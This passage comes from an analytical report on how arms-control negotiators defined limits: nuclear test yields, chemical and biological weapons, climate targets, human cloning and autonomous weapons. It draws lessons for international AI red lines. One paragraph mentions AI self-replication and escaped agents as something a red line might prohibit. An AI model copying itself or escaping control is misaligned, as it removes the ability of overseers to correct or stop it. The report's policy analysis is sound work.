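Even this generous limit was hard to check. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would register about magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula would put the same signal at about 470 kilotons, an apparent serious violation. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists attributed the high estimates to the difference in geology. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the two sides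 agreed on new verification rules, according to the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997).

A benchmark score in an AI treaty could cause the same trouble. Negotiators would need to check what the score means for each kind of model and, judging by the 1988 measurements, should do so together.

### Twenty years of preparation

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work on exchanging seismic data between countries. Governments let the group design and try out a monitoring system, but not decide whether the system was good enough for a test ban. That question had divided the scientists of 1959.

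The Group kept working through the worst years of the late Cold War. It ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and began another in 1995. When governments opened negotiations on a full ban in January 1994, they instructed their delegates to take the Group's work into account. The treaty's monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, the same number as in a plan from 1960.

This is probably the best example of what a dialogue between scientists and diplomats can do. When the politics changed, delegates had a design that experts from rival countries had already tried, even though the scientists had not persuaded anyone to stop testing.

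### A ban without a definition

Negotiators in the 1990s still had to decide what counted as a nuclear test. The five recognised nuclear powers wanted some very small tests to remain allowed, partly so they could check that old weapons were safe. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that each preferred a limit that suited its own laboratories.

| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow, in TNT equivalent |
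|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | 40 to 50 kilograms |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons, reportedly |
| China | None officially; reportedly hundreds of tons if the others insisted on a threshold |

The highest French figure is more than 160,000 times the American one. All these numbers were precise, but each would have given some countries more useful tests than others. The Americans could learn a lot from tiny explosions, so the others were suspicious of a very low limit. Countries without nuclear weapons generally opposed any threshold, though some had been willing to overlook extremely small tests.

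In June 1995 India proposed defining the prohibited event as any release of nuclear energy caused by squeezing or assembling nuclear material "by chemical explosive or other means". According to *Unfinished Business*, a history from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, this wording would have banned some laboratory fusion research, which India itself wanted to do. It would also have allowed explosions for civilian purposes, which India said it opposed. Australian, British and German diplomats ridiculed the text. India offered to revise it, but Western delegations did not take up the offer.

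The United States decided from the start not to seek a technical definition. The American analysis of the treaty, published on the Federation of American Scientists' website as *Article I*, calls such a definition unnecessary and probably "problematic". A definition would have had to distinguish bomb tests from reactors, laser experiments and a dozen other activities that release nuclear energy. Each distinction would have reopened the argument over what the laboratories could keep doing.

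Political pressure from outside the talks helped end the deadlock. In June 1995 France announced that it would resume nuclear testing in the Pacific, which led to protests and boycotts of French wine in many countries. In Washington, a panel of senior scientists reported that tests below one kiloton would add little to the safety of existing weapons. France gave up its demand for a threshold on 10 August, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. Britain followed in September, and China and Russia in the spring of 1996.

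The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records. It does not define an explosion or mention zero yield. The understanding that the treaty sets a zero-yield standard rests on statements the nuclear powers made during the talks. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, about 38 years after experts first met in Geneva.

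The ban has worked fairly well despite lacking a definition. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by the time the treaty was ready, and fewer than 12 in the three decades since. The treaty has 179 parties but has never entered into force, because 44 particular countries must ratify it and nine of them have not. The nine include the United States, China and India, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

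### Does zero mean zero?

The missing definition matters again. On 6 February 2026, an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had muffled explosions to weaken their seismic signals, the method RAND's physicists described in 1959. China replied that it keeps to its moratorium on testing.

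The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had found no event that day consistent with a nuclear test. But the network reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). The treaty gives countries ways to follow up on a suspected test, but they can't use them until it is in force.

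A second American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details later that month. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026), which cites Newsweek, a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near China's test site. Yeaw thought it was very probably a single "supercritical" explosion, one in which the nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The United States still carries out subcritical tests, in which the reaction dies away.

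The United States draws the boundary of a nuclear explosion between subcritical and supercritical tests. This boundary is sensible, but it isn't in the treaty's text, and a seismograph thousands of kilometres away cannot distinguish the two kinds of test. An inspector would need suitable instruments near the experiment. The United States has also accused Russia of supercritical tests. President Trump said at the end of 2025 that he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis", and Russia answered that it would resume tests only if Washington did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

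In 1995 the Pentagon wanted a 500-ton limit on nuclear tests, which would have roughly matched what the monitoring network can detect. But that limit would have let the nuclear powers develop small new weapons. Zero was the only limit that every country could accept as fair, although it is the hardest to verify.

### Chemical weapons: purposes and lists

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not ban all poisonous substances, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics.

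The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Its type and quantity must also fit that purpose. The treaty therefore lets a plastics company keep a large tank of phosgene, which would be a chemical weapon if an army loaded it into shells.

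Intentions are hard to inspect, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Chemists could help governments sort substances by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

| List | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold no more than one tonne of all listed chemicals together, for research, medicine or protection |
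| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants that handle more than one tonne a year must declare it |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it |

Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. This mattered in March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. No Novichok agent was on the lists at the time, but using one as a weapon was already illegal because of its purpose. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 through a simplified procedure for technical changes, which does not require governments to ratify the treaty again. The change took effect in June 2020.

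Science did not settle every definition. Countries disagreed about tear gas, which many police forces use. The final text lets police use it but forbids it as a "method of warfare", a phrase the text does not define. It also left unclear which other chemicals police may use. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties did not vote until 2021 that police may not spray chemicals of this kind.

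Detailed talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in a working group in 1980, and negotiators finished the treaty in 1992. Chemical companies helped work out inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets, and governments rehearsed inspections at real factories. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed to destroy the bulk of their stocks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks as proof that such agreements can work. However, Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the convention in 2013.

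### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention much faster. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed the convention in 1972. Its ban also depends on purpose. Nobody may develop or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. But the negotiators left out lists of agents, numerical limits and inspectors, and did not define biological agents or peaceful purposes.

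Negotiators agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, partly because it required little. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union expected no inspections and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked government experts to find out whether science could provide a way to verify the ban, which the diplomats had left out of the treaty. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite images, site visits and sampling. They concluded that no single measure could verify the ban but that some combinations might help. Governments read this conclusion both as encouragement and as a warning.

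Negotiations on a legally binding protocol followed in 1995. Russia wanted agreed definitions, including limits on the quantities of dangerous agents that a laboratory could hold. Several Western countries objected that quantities below the limits would start to look legal, which would weaken the original ban.

They had a good argument from biology, because living agents grow. With enough nutrients and a large enough fermenter, a laboratory that kept one gram of bacteria doubling every half hour could in theory have a tonne after 20 doublings, or ten hours. An inspector who found one gram in the morning would know little about how much the laboratory would have that night. An AI model's weights can also be multiplied, by copying them, and this takes less than ten hours.

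By 2001 the chairman had a full draft of about 200 pages. In July of that year the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. No other country was willing to go ahead without the Americans, and the talks collapsed. Critics blamed the Bush administration's dislike of treaties, which surely contributed, but the American objection about detection had some basis, because the experts of 1993 had also been unable to promise that inspectors would find a hidden programme.

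### Climate: scientists and delegates in one room

The 1992 climate convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and "dangerous" is as vague as any word in the proposed AI red lines. At a 2010 conference in Cancún, governments agreed to hold global warming below 2°C. Small island states feared that this much warming would leave some of them under water and wanted a limit of 1.5°C. As a compromise, governments promised to review the limit between 2013 and 2015.

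For this review they created a Structured Expert Dialogue, in which delegates from any country could question climate scientists directly in a series of open meetings. A Swiss scientist and a Chinese economist ran it, and more than 70 experts took part. The scientists described what would happen to coral reefs, harvests and sea levels at different temperatures, but did not say which temperature was safe. Delegates asked about the cases that mattered to them.

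In their May 2015 report, the two organisers wrote that it was wrong to treat warming of up to 2°C as safe. They preferred to call 2°C a "defence line" and advised governments to push it as low as possible, while admitting that the science on 1.5°C was less robust. A few countries, notably Saudi Arabia, resisted making this a formal conclusion. That December, the Paris Agreement set the goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

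It is hard to say how much of that wording came from the dialogue, because more than 100 countries had already supported 1.5°C in some form and the island states bargained hard in Paris. But the dialogue made it much harder to claim that scientists had found 2°C of warming harmless, and it gave delegates two years to get used to the evidence before they had to decide.

The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit is not precisely defined. The agreement does not specify which years count as "pre-industrial" or how long warming must stay above 1.5°C before the world has passed the limit. The year 2024 was probably the first to be more than 1.5°C warmer than the late 19th century, but scientists generally say that the limit refers to an average over about 20 years. The limit also applies to the whole planet, so no single country breaks the agreement when the world crosses it, whereas an AI red line would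 have to bind specific parties.

### Human cloning: clear science, no treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings. A quick agreement looked very likely. Dolly the sheep had been born five years earlier, several people had announced plans to clone a child, and almost no government wanted to allow it.

Scientists had no trouble defining human cloning. To clone a person, a laboratory would replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, let the egg develop into an early embryo and place the embryo in a womb. Researchers who wanted stem cells for medicine would create an embryo the same way but use it in the laboratory. A treaty could have banned the transfer to a womb and let each country set its own rules for research.

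The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban human cloning both for reproduction and for research, because they considered it wrong to create human embryos for research. Britain, China and Belgium were among the countries that wanted to protect research cloning. In November 2003 a UN General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years, though the Assembly later shortened the delay to one. By the end of 2004 supporters of the full ban and supporters of a ban on reproductive cloning alone had given up on a treaty.

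In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Countries that oppose embryo research can read this as a complete ban, but Britain could read it as no obstacle to research and said after the vote that it would carry on.

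The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines count this declaration as a success and credit it with establishing "a crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning. That is generous, because many countries had already banned reproductive cloning or were about to, and the declaration did not bind the others. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since, but cloning animals often fails or produces sick offspring, which is a strong deterrent by itself.

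The case is more useful as a warning, because nearly everyone agreed on a narrow prohibition but failed to get it when some governments insisted on a wider one. A red line on AI self-replication could fail in the same way if delegates who want to stop escaped agents have to negotiate a single text with delegates who want to stop automated AI research altogether.

### What made agreement possible?

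| | Measurable quantity? | How fast did the technology change? | Who held it? | Did the main powers want a deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Yes, but only indirectly | Slowly for bombs, quickly for detection | States | In part in 1963; on zero yield by 1996; not enough to ratify | A ban after 38 years, still not in force |
| Chemical weapons | Yes for listed chemicals, no for purpose | Slowly | States and many firms | Yes, by about 1990 | A binding ban with inspectors after 12 years |
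| Biological weapons | Hardly, since agents grow | Quickly | States, firms and universities | Yes to a ban, no to inspections | A ban in about four years; no protocol after ten more |
| Climate | Yes, temperature | Slowly | Firms and states everywhere | Partly | A shared limit after 23 years |
| Human cloning | Not needed; a yes-or-no act | Fairly quickly | Laboratories | Only to the narrow ban | A non-binding declaration after under four years |

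Five cases are too few to prove anything, but they count against the assumption that a measurable quantity or exact science is enough to produce agreement. A measurable quantity helped the climate negotiators and the chemical inspectors. But the seismologists of 1959 disagreed even though they could all read a seismograph, and in 1995 the nuclear powers had a suitable unit but proposed five different numbers. The cloning treaty failed even though the science was exact.

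The wishes of the main powers explain more of these outcomes than the technical work does. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days once Washington, London and Moscow had decided to settle for it, and the 1995 argument over thresholds ended within weeks of the protests against France. The biological protocol failed when one power withdrew its support. The technical work probably mattered too, because governments can want a deal more when they know they can check it. The comprehensive test ban and the chemical convention both drew on years of trials and rehearsals that began before a treaty was certain.

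AI resembles biology more than nuclear testing. In both AI and biology, the technology changes quickly, a small quantity can become a large one almost at once, and much of the dangerous material also has peaceful uses. Of the earlier treaty talks, those on biological weapons are the least encouraging precedent for inspections.

In some respects AI has no good precedent. An underground nuclear explosion sends a signal through the whole planet even if the government responsible wants to hide it, but a dangerous model on a company's servers sends out no such signal. A model's measured ability also depends partly on the tester's skill, whereas the strength of a bomb does not depend on who measures it.

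The leading AI developers also have a much stronger reason than chemical firms did to ask for a narrow definition. Most chemical firms could support a ban on chemical weapons because they earned little or nothing from making them. But a capability line would restrict the AI developers' main product, systems that work alone for long periods and write better software.

The largest difference is time. The Group of Scientific Experts had 18 years before the final test-ban talks opened, and the physics of explosions did not change during those years. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, as the draft superintelligence treaty assumes, it would fall by a factor of nearly 400 million over 18 years. A computing threshold that a similar group set in its first year would be meaningless by its last.

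AI testers can gather far more evidence than the experts of 1958, who had to design a worldwide network from data on a single explosion. Scientists from rival countries could run the same test on the same AI model a thousand times in a week and find out where they disagree before their governments have taken sides.

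## Why have talks on autonomous weapons not settled "meaningful human control"?

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, longer than experts and diplomats have spent on any other limit on AI. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it chooses and attacks targets by itself. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator chooses the targets, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

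Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase attracts wide support because hardly anyone objects to meaningful control, but governments disagree about what makes control meaningful. The negotiators in Geneva have never adopted the phrase as a standard.

### Twelve years of drafts

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its members asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings, a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The group's members speak for their governments, so they debate technical and political questions together.

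In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles addressed control only by referring to "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An officer who approves every strike would fit this wording, but so might an engineer who tested the software years earlier.

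In 2023 they gave the group a harder task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group had to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. By his account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, though he also held many informal consultations. The group adopted its final report in September 2026.

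Votes in the UN General Assembly put pressure on the Geneva talks. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3, but these asked mainly for reports and consultations. In October 2026, almost as many states, 163, backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee for the more demanding step of negotiating an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

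The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, while France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules. Russia objected on the first day to the presence of observers such as the European Union. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings.

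The delegates accepted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The expert group has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A treaty is still possible in 2028, but because the mandate requires consensus, any one country can prevent it.

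### Five definitions of the weapon

For its first expert meeting in 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons by what they do. The United States has used a similar definition since 2012, but has a separate category for "semi-autonomous" weapons. These engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, they include "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to the target after launch.

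China set out a much narrower definition in a 2018 position paper and used the same features in 2022 to describe the weapons it considered unacceptable. Russia's 2019 definition is narrow in other ways.

| Who | What makes a weapon autonomous | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2014 | It can "independently select and attack targets" | Weapons whose operators choose the target |
| United States, since 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Most homing missiles |
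| China, 2018 | It is lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations | Nearly everything an army would want to buy |
| Russia, 2019 | It is an unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator | Munitions, and perhaps anything a person launches |
| Expert group, September 2026 | It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by the person operating it | Weapons that cannot do all of this alone |

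Before the group adopted its wording, the chair stated for the record how delegates should read it, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do. Some delegations had proposed using its purpose or main function instead, but the group did not accept this. He also said a weapon can fall outside the definition if its operator chooses a particular enemy formation that officers have identified. If the operator chooses only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, the definition applies.

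These clarifications are useful because, for example, a manufacturer cannot escape the definition by describing an armed drone as mainly a surveillance aircraft. But in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds a new problem with the phrase "a combination … operating together". Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles can change during the battle. Sari argues that under the new wording, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing.

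### A drone that hunts radars

Suppose a crew launches a drone to circle over 20 kilometres of front line for two hours. The drone dives on any radar whose signal matches its library of enemy radars, and the explosion will probably kill the radar's operators. The crew can call the drone back, but it can strike without their approval. Israel's Harpy, sold to China in the 1990s, hunts radars in a similar way.

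| Who | Is it an autonomous weapon? | Would their rules ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | Not if its users can predict and limit its effects; a radar is an acceptable target |
| United States | Yes, because the crew chose a type of target and not particular radars | No, but senior officials must review it |
| China | No, because the crew can call it back | No |
| Russia | Probably not, because it is a munition and a crew launches it | No |
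| Expert group | Yes | Only if it cannot comply with the laws of war |

Three of the five definitions cover the drone, but none comes with a rule that would ban it outright. Governments can therefore agree that something is an autonomous weapon without settling what they may do with it.

The results change if the drone looks for people carrying rifles rather than for radars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban "in all circumstances" on systems that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC's lawyers find it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not carry a serious risk of breaking the law, for example by killing soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The expert group's draft had no such ban in August,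 and the ICRC was still asking for one in November.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship is always a military target, unlike a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. Both proposals are easier to apply than "meaningful human control" because they depend on what the weapon is programmed to attack. An engineer with access to the software could check that, but would have to check again if someone loaded a new target library.

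### What happened to "control"

In late 2025 the negotiators were using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's *Rolling text* (2025) included practical measures to go with it, under which users should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the system may make alone. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly unless a person intervenes, and someone should be able to deactivate it in time.

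These measures could become an operational definition if they had numbers. The radar-hunting drone might count as under control if it flew for no more than two hours, stayed within a marked area and made only one attack. The negotiators gave no numbers, and a limit that suits a drone over an empty desert would be far too loose over a city.

The final report of September 2026 still requires human control and judgement, but Russia and the United States insisted on removing other provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators deleted references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability is a particular loss because it would let investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a target. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement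 at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also wanted flexibility on human judgement.

The US military's rules call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but set no fixed minimum. Russia's delegate said in September that human control is important but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". On this reading, a government cannot fall short, because it sets its own standard. China's disarmament ambassador has said that weapons should remain under human control, without defining what counts as control. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

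### Why it has taken so long

Some of the delay comes from a technical difficulty. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, describes how armies added autonomy gradually. Software first helped to identify and rank targets, then to time the shot, and eventually the US military deployed weapons that combined all the steps. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defences that could shoot down incoming missiles automatically under human supervision, because nobody could approve each shot in time. A treaty that required approval for every shot would ban these defences. How much control is enough therefore has to depend on the weapon and the setting, which is hard to put into a short rule.

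The events of September, though, happened because a few governments did not want the language the negotiators had found, not because of this difficulty. The ICRC considered the August draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, and the deleted words, such as "reliability", are no more obscure than many in ordinary military contracts.

Those governments could get their way because of the consensus rule. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its members, so a majority vote would have been enough to start negotiations. The CCW has not restricted a new type of weapon in 30 years, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left it to conclude their own treaty in 2008. Supporters of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons could do the same. But a treaty without Russia and the United States would,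 at least at first, settle the meaning of control only among countries that already agree on it.

States also prefer definitions that exclude their own weapons. Russia's exclusion of ordnance suits a country that uses large numbers of exploding drones, and the American category of semi-autonomous weapons protects missiles the United States already owns. China's definition would allow it to support a ban without giving up much. China was open to a new protocol in November, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's reporting.

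The pattern is consistent enough to suggest that military interests have delayed agreement more than technical difficulty has, and the consensus rule lets a single government block agreement to protect those interests. This doesn't prove bad faith, since an American officer could sincerely believe that a missile that follows a chosen target raises no new moral problem.

### Did the talks fail?

After the conference, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that states were content to talk "for the 14th year" while the weapons enabled atrocities, the Los Angeles Times reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres had wanted.

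Nakamitsu has a reasonable case on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Governments had no common description in 2014, and they now have one that Russia, China and the United States all accepted, along with the chair's record of how to read it. Support for negotiating from the group's text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Austria's delegate regretted the last-minute deletions but said the common understandings were "no minor feat".

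Tegmark's view fits the record on human control better. In 2019 states accepted human involvement in "various forms", and the statements by Russia and Turkey in 2026 allow nearly as wide a range. The practical measures in the 2025 draft had narrowed this range, but governments still disagree about whether such measures bind them to anything new. Meanwhile, their armies are gaining experience with autonomous weapons. That experience may help negotiators see where control fails, but it also gives each army more to lose from a strict rule.

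### The same words in Washington and Beijing

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University was one of two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who published proposals in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met. He called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United States and China could not use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* also reports that his proposed red lines would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare.

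Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that the United States and China should let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. "Start" would also need a definition, because if a general approves a week-long operation on Monday and an AI agent chooses to enter a nuclear command network on Thursday, the two countries could disagree about whether a person started that attack.

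Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents so that one government can tell the other that an attack was an accident. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The dialogue's Chinese and American participants have held 14 rounds of talks since 2019 and have worked on vocabulary for years. Early on, they found that they couldn't understand each other's positions without shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary together (Brookings, 2025). But a glossary can record what each side's experts mean by control without committing either military to a minimum level of it.

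Jiang's concern applies to the Biden–Xi pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, notes that a country can still use AI for much else in nuclear command, from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting. Two countries could therefore both keep the pledge and still use AI very differently.

| Step | Country A | Country B |
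|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Officers read the radar and satellite data | AI reads the data and reports an attack |
| Checking the warning | Officers compare two independent sources | AI gives a probability |
| Preparing a response | Staff offer several options, including waiting | AI recommends one target list |
| Deciding | The president | The president |

Both countries keep the pledge as it stands. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. It suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks at each step and looking for red lines that both sides can accept. For example, the two governments could agree that before any launch, officers must examine some of the evidence without AI and give the president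 at least one option that no AI system proposed.

That rule would exclude Country B's arrangement. Even without inspections, it would make clear to each country's own officers what the promise required. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang says that defining human control in practice will take more research on actual military uses of AI. Both armies keep most of the relevant details secret.

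### Approval as a formality

An officer who studies the evidence for a strike and one who approves it without looking can leave the same entry in a computer log. The second officer may be lazy, may be under orders to hurry, or may have learned to trust the machine because it is usually right. Engineers call the last of these automation bias, and the 2025 draft asked states to prevent it as far as possible.

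In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system had marked for attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders could not settle the matter by examining the strikes, because the damage does not depend on how long someone spent reviewing the target.

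An investigator also couldn't tell from the number of strikes alone whether human control was meaningful. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, according to Antena 3. A single officer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, while ten officers dividing the targets among them would have had over 14 minutes for each. The investigator would have to know how many people reviewed the targets and what else they were doing.

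Rejections are a better clue, but they take time to add up. Suppose a system is wrong about 2 per cent of its targets, and a careful officer catches every mistake. The officer still has a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing to reject among the first 50 targets. After 200 targets the chance falls to about 2 per cent, so an unbroken record of approvals becomes suspicious, but by then the attacks have taken place. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 targets, even 200 approvals in a row are almost no evidence of whether the officer is checking carefully.

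Even a careful officer may have little control if the machine supplies all the evidence. The screen might show a blurred vehicle and the words "rocket launcher, 94 per cent", but not a second image in which the vehicle is clearly a lorry carrying pipes. The officer could study the first image for ten minutes and still approve the strike.

An army could test its officers by adding false targets to a training exercise and counting how many they reject. It could vary the time allowed and the evidence on the screen to find out when their approval stops making a difference. But officers may be more careful in an exercise than after several nights of war, and an army is unlikely to let a rival watch the test.

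## Should the treaty text itself be precise, and who would write the details?

A treaty on military AI could require "meaningful human control" over every strike, or it could require an officer to spend five minutes on each target and check two independent sources. Lawyers call the first kind of provision a standard and the second a rule. Under a standard, someone decides after the event whether the conduct was good enough, whereas the drafters of a rule decide that in advance, so an investigator only has to establish the facts. Despite their name, the technical standards that engineering bodies publish are mostly rules in this sense.

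A precise rule takes more work to write than a general standard but less work to apply, so it is worth the extra work when the same question comes up often. British law uses both against drunk drivers. It sets an alcohol limit and separately makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink, whatever the breath test shows. The limit lets the police deal quickly with thousands of ordinary cases, and the general offence covers a driver who is plainly incapable at a lower level. An AI treaty could also combine the two, but its drafters would have to decide which belongs in the main text, because that text is the hardest part to change.

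### The case for looser words

People who face an exact limit tend to go right up to it. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit cruisers to 10,000 tons. Their shipyards then built cruisers of about 10,000 tons, larger than most already in service. A ban on "excessively large" cruisers would have given them no exact limit to build up to, but each navy would have had its own idea of what was excessive.

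Exact wording also goes out of date, and drafters who set a limit early may measure the wrong thing. In 2020, they might well have limited models to 175 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Much smaller models outperformed GPT-3 within a few years. One of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues complained about concrete red lines for this reason.

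General words last longer because lawyers can apply them to new inventions. An article on the law website Just Security calls this "evolutionary interpretation". Its example is a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, issued 51 years after Hiroshima, in which the International Court of Justice held that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all weapons, whatever the technology. But these general rules left the hardest case open, because the Court could not say definitively whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake.

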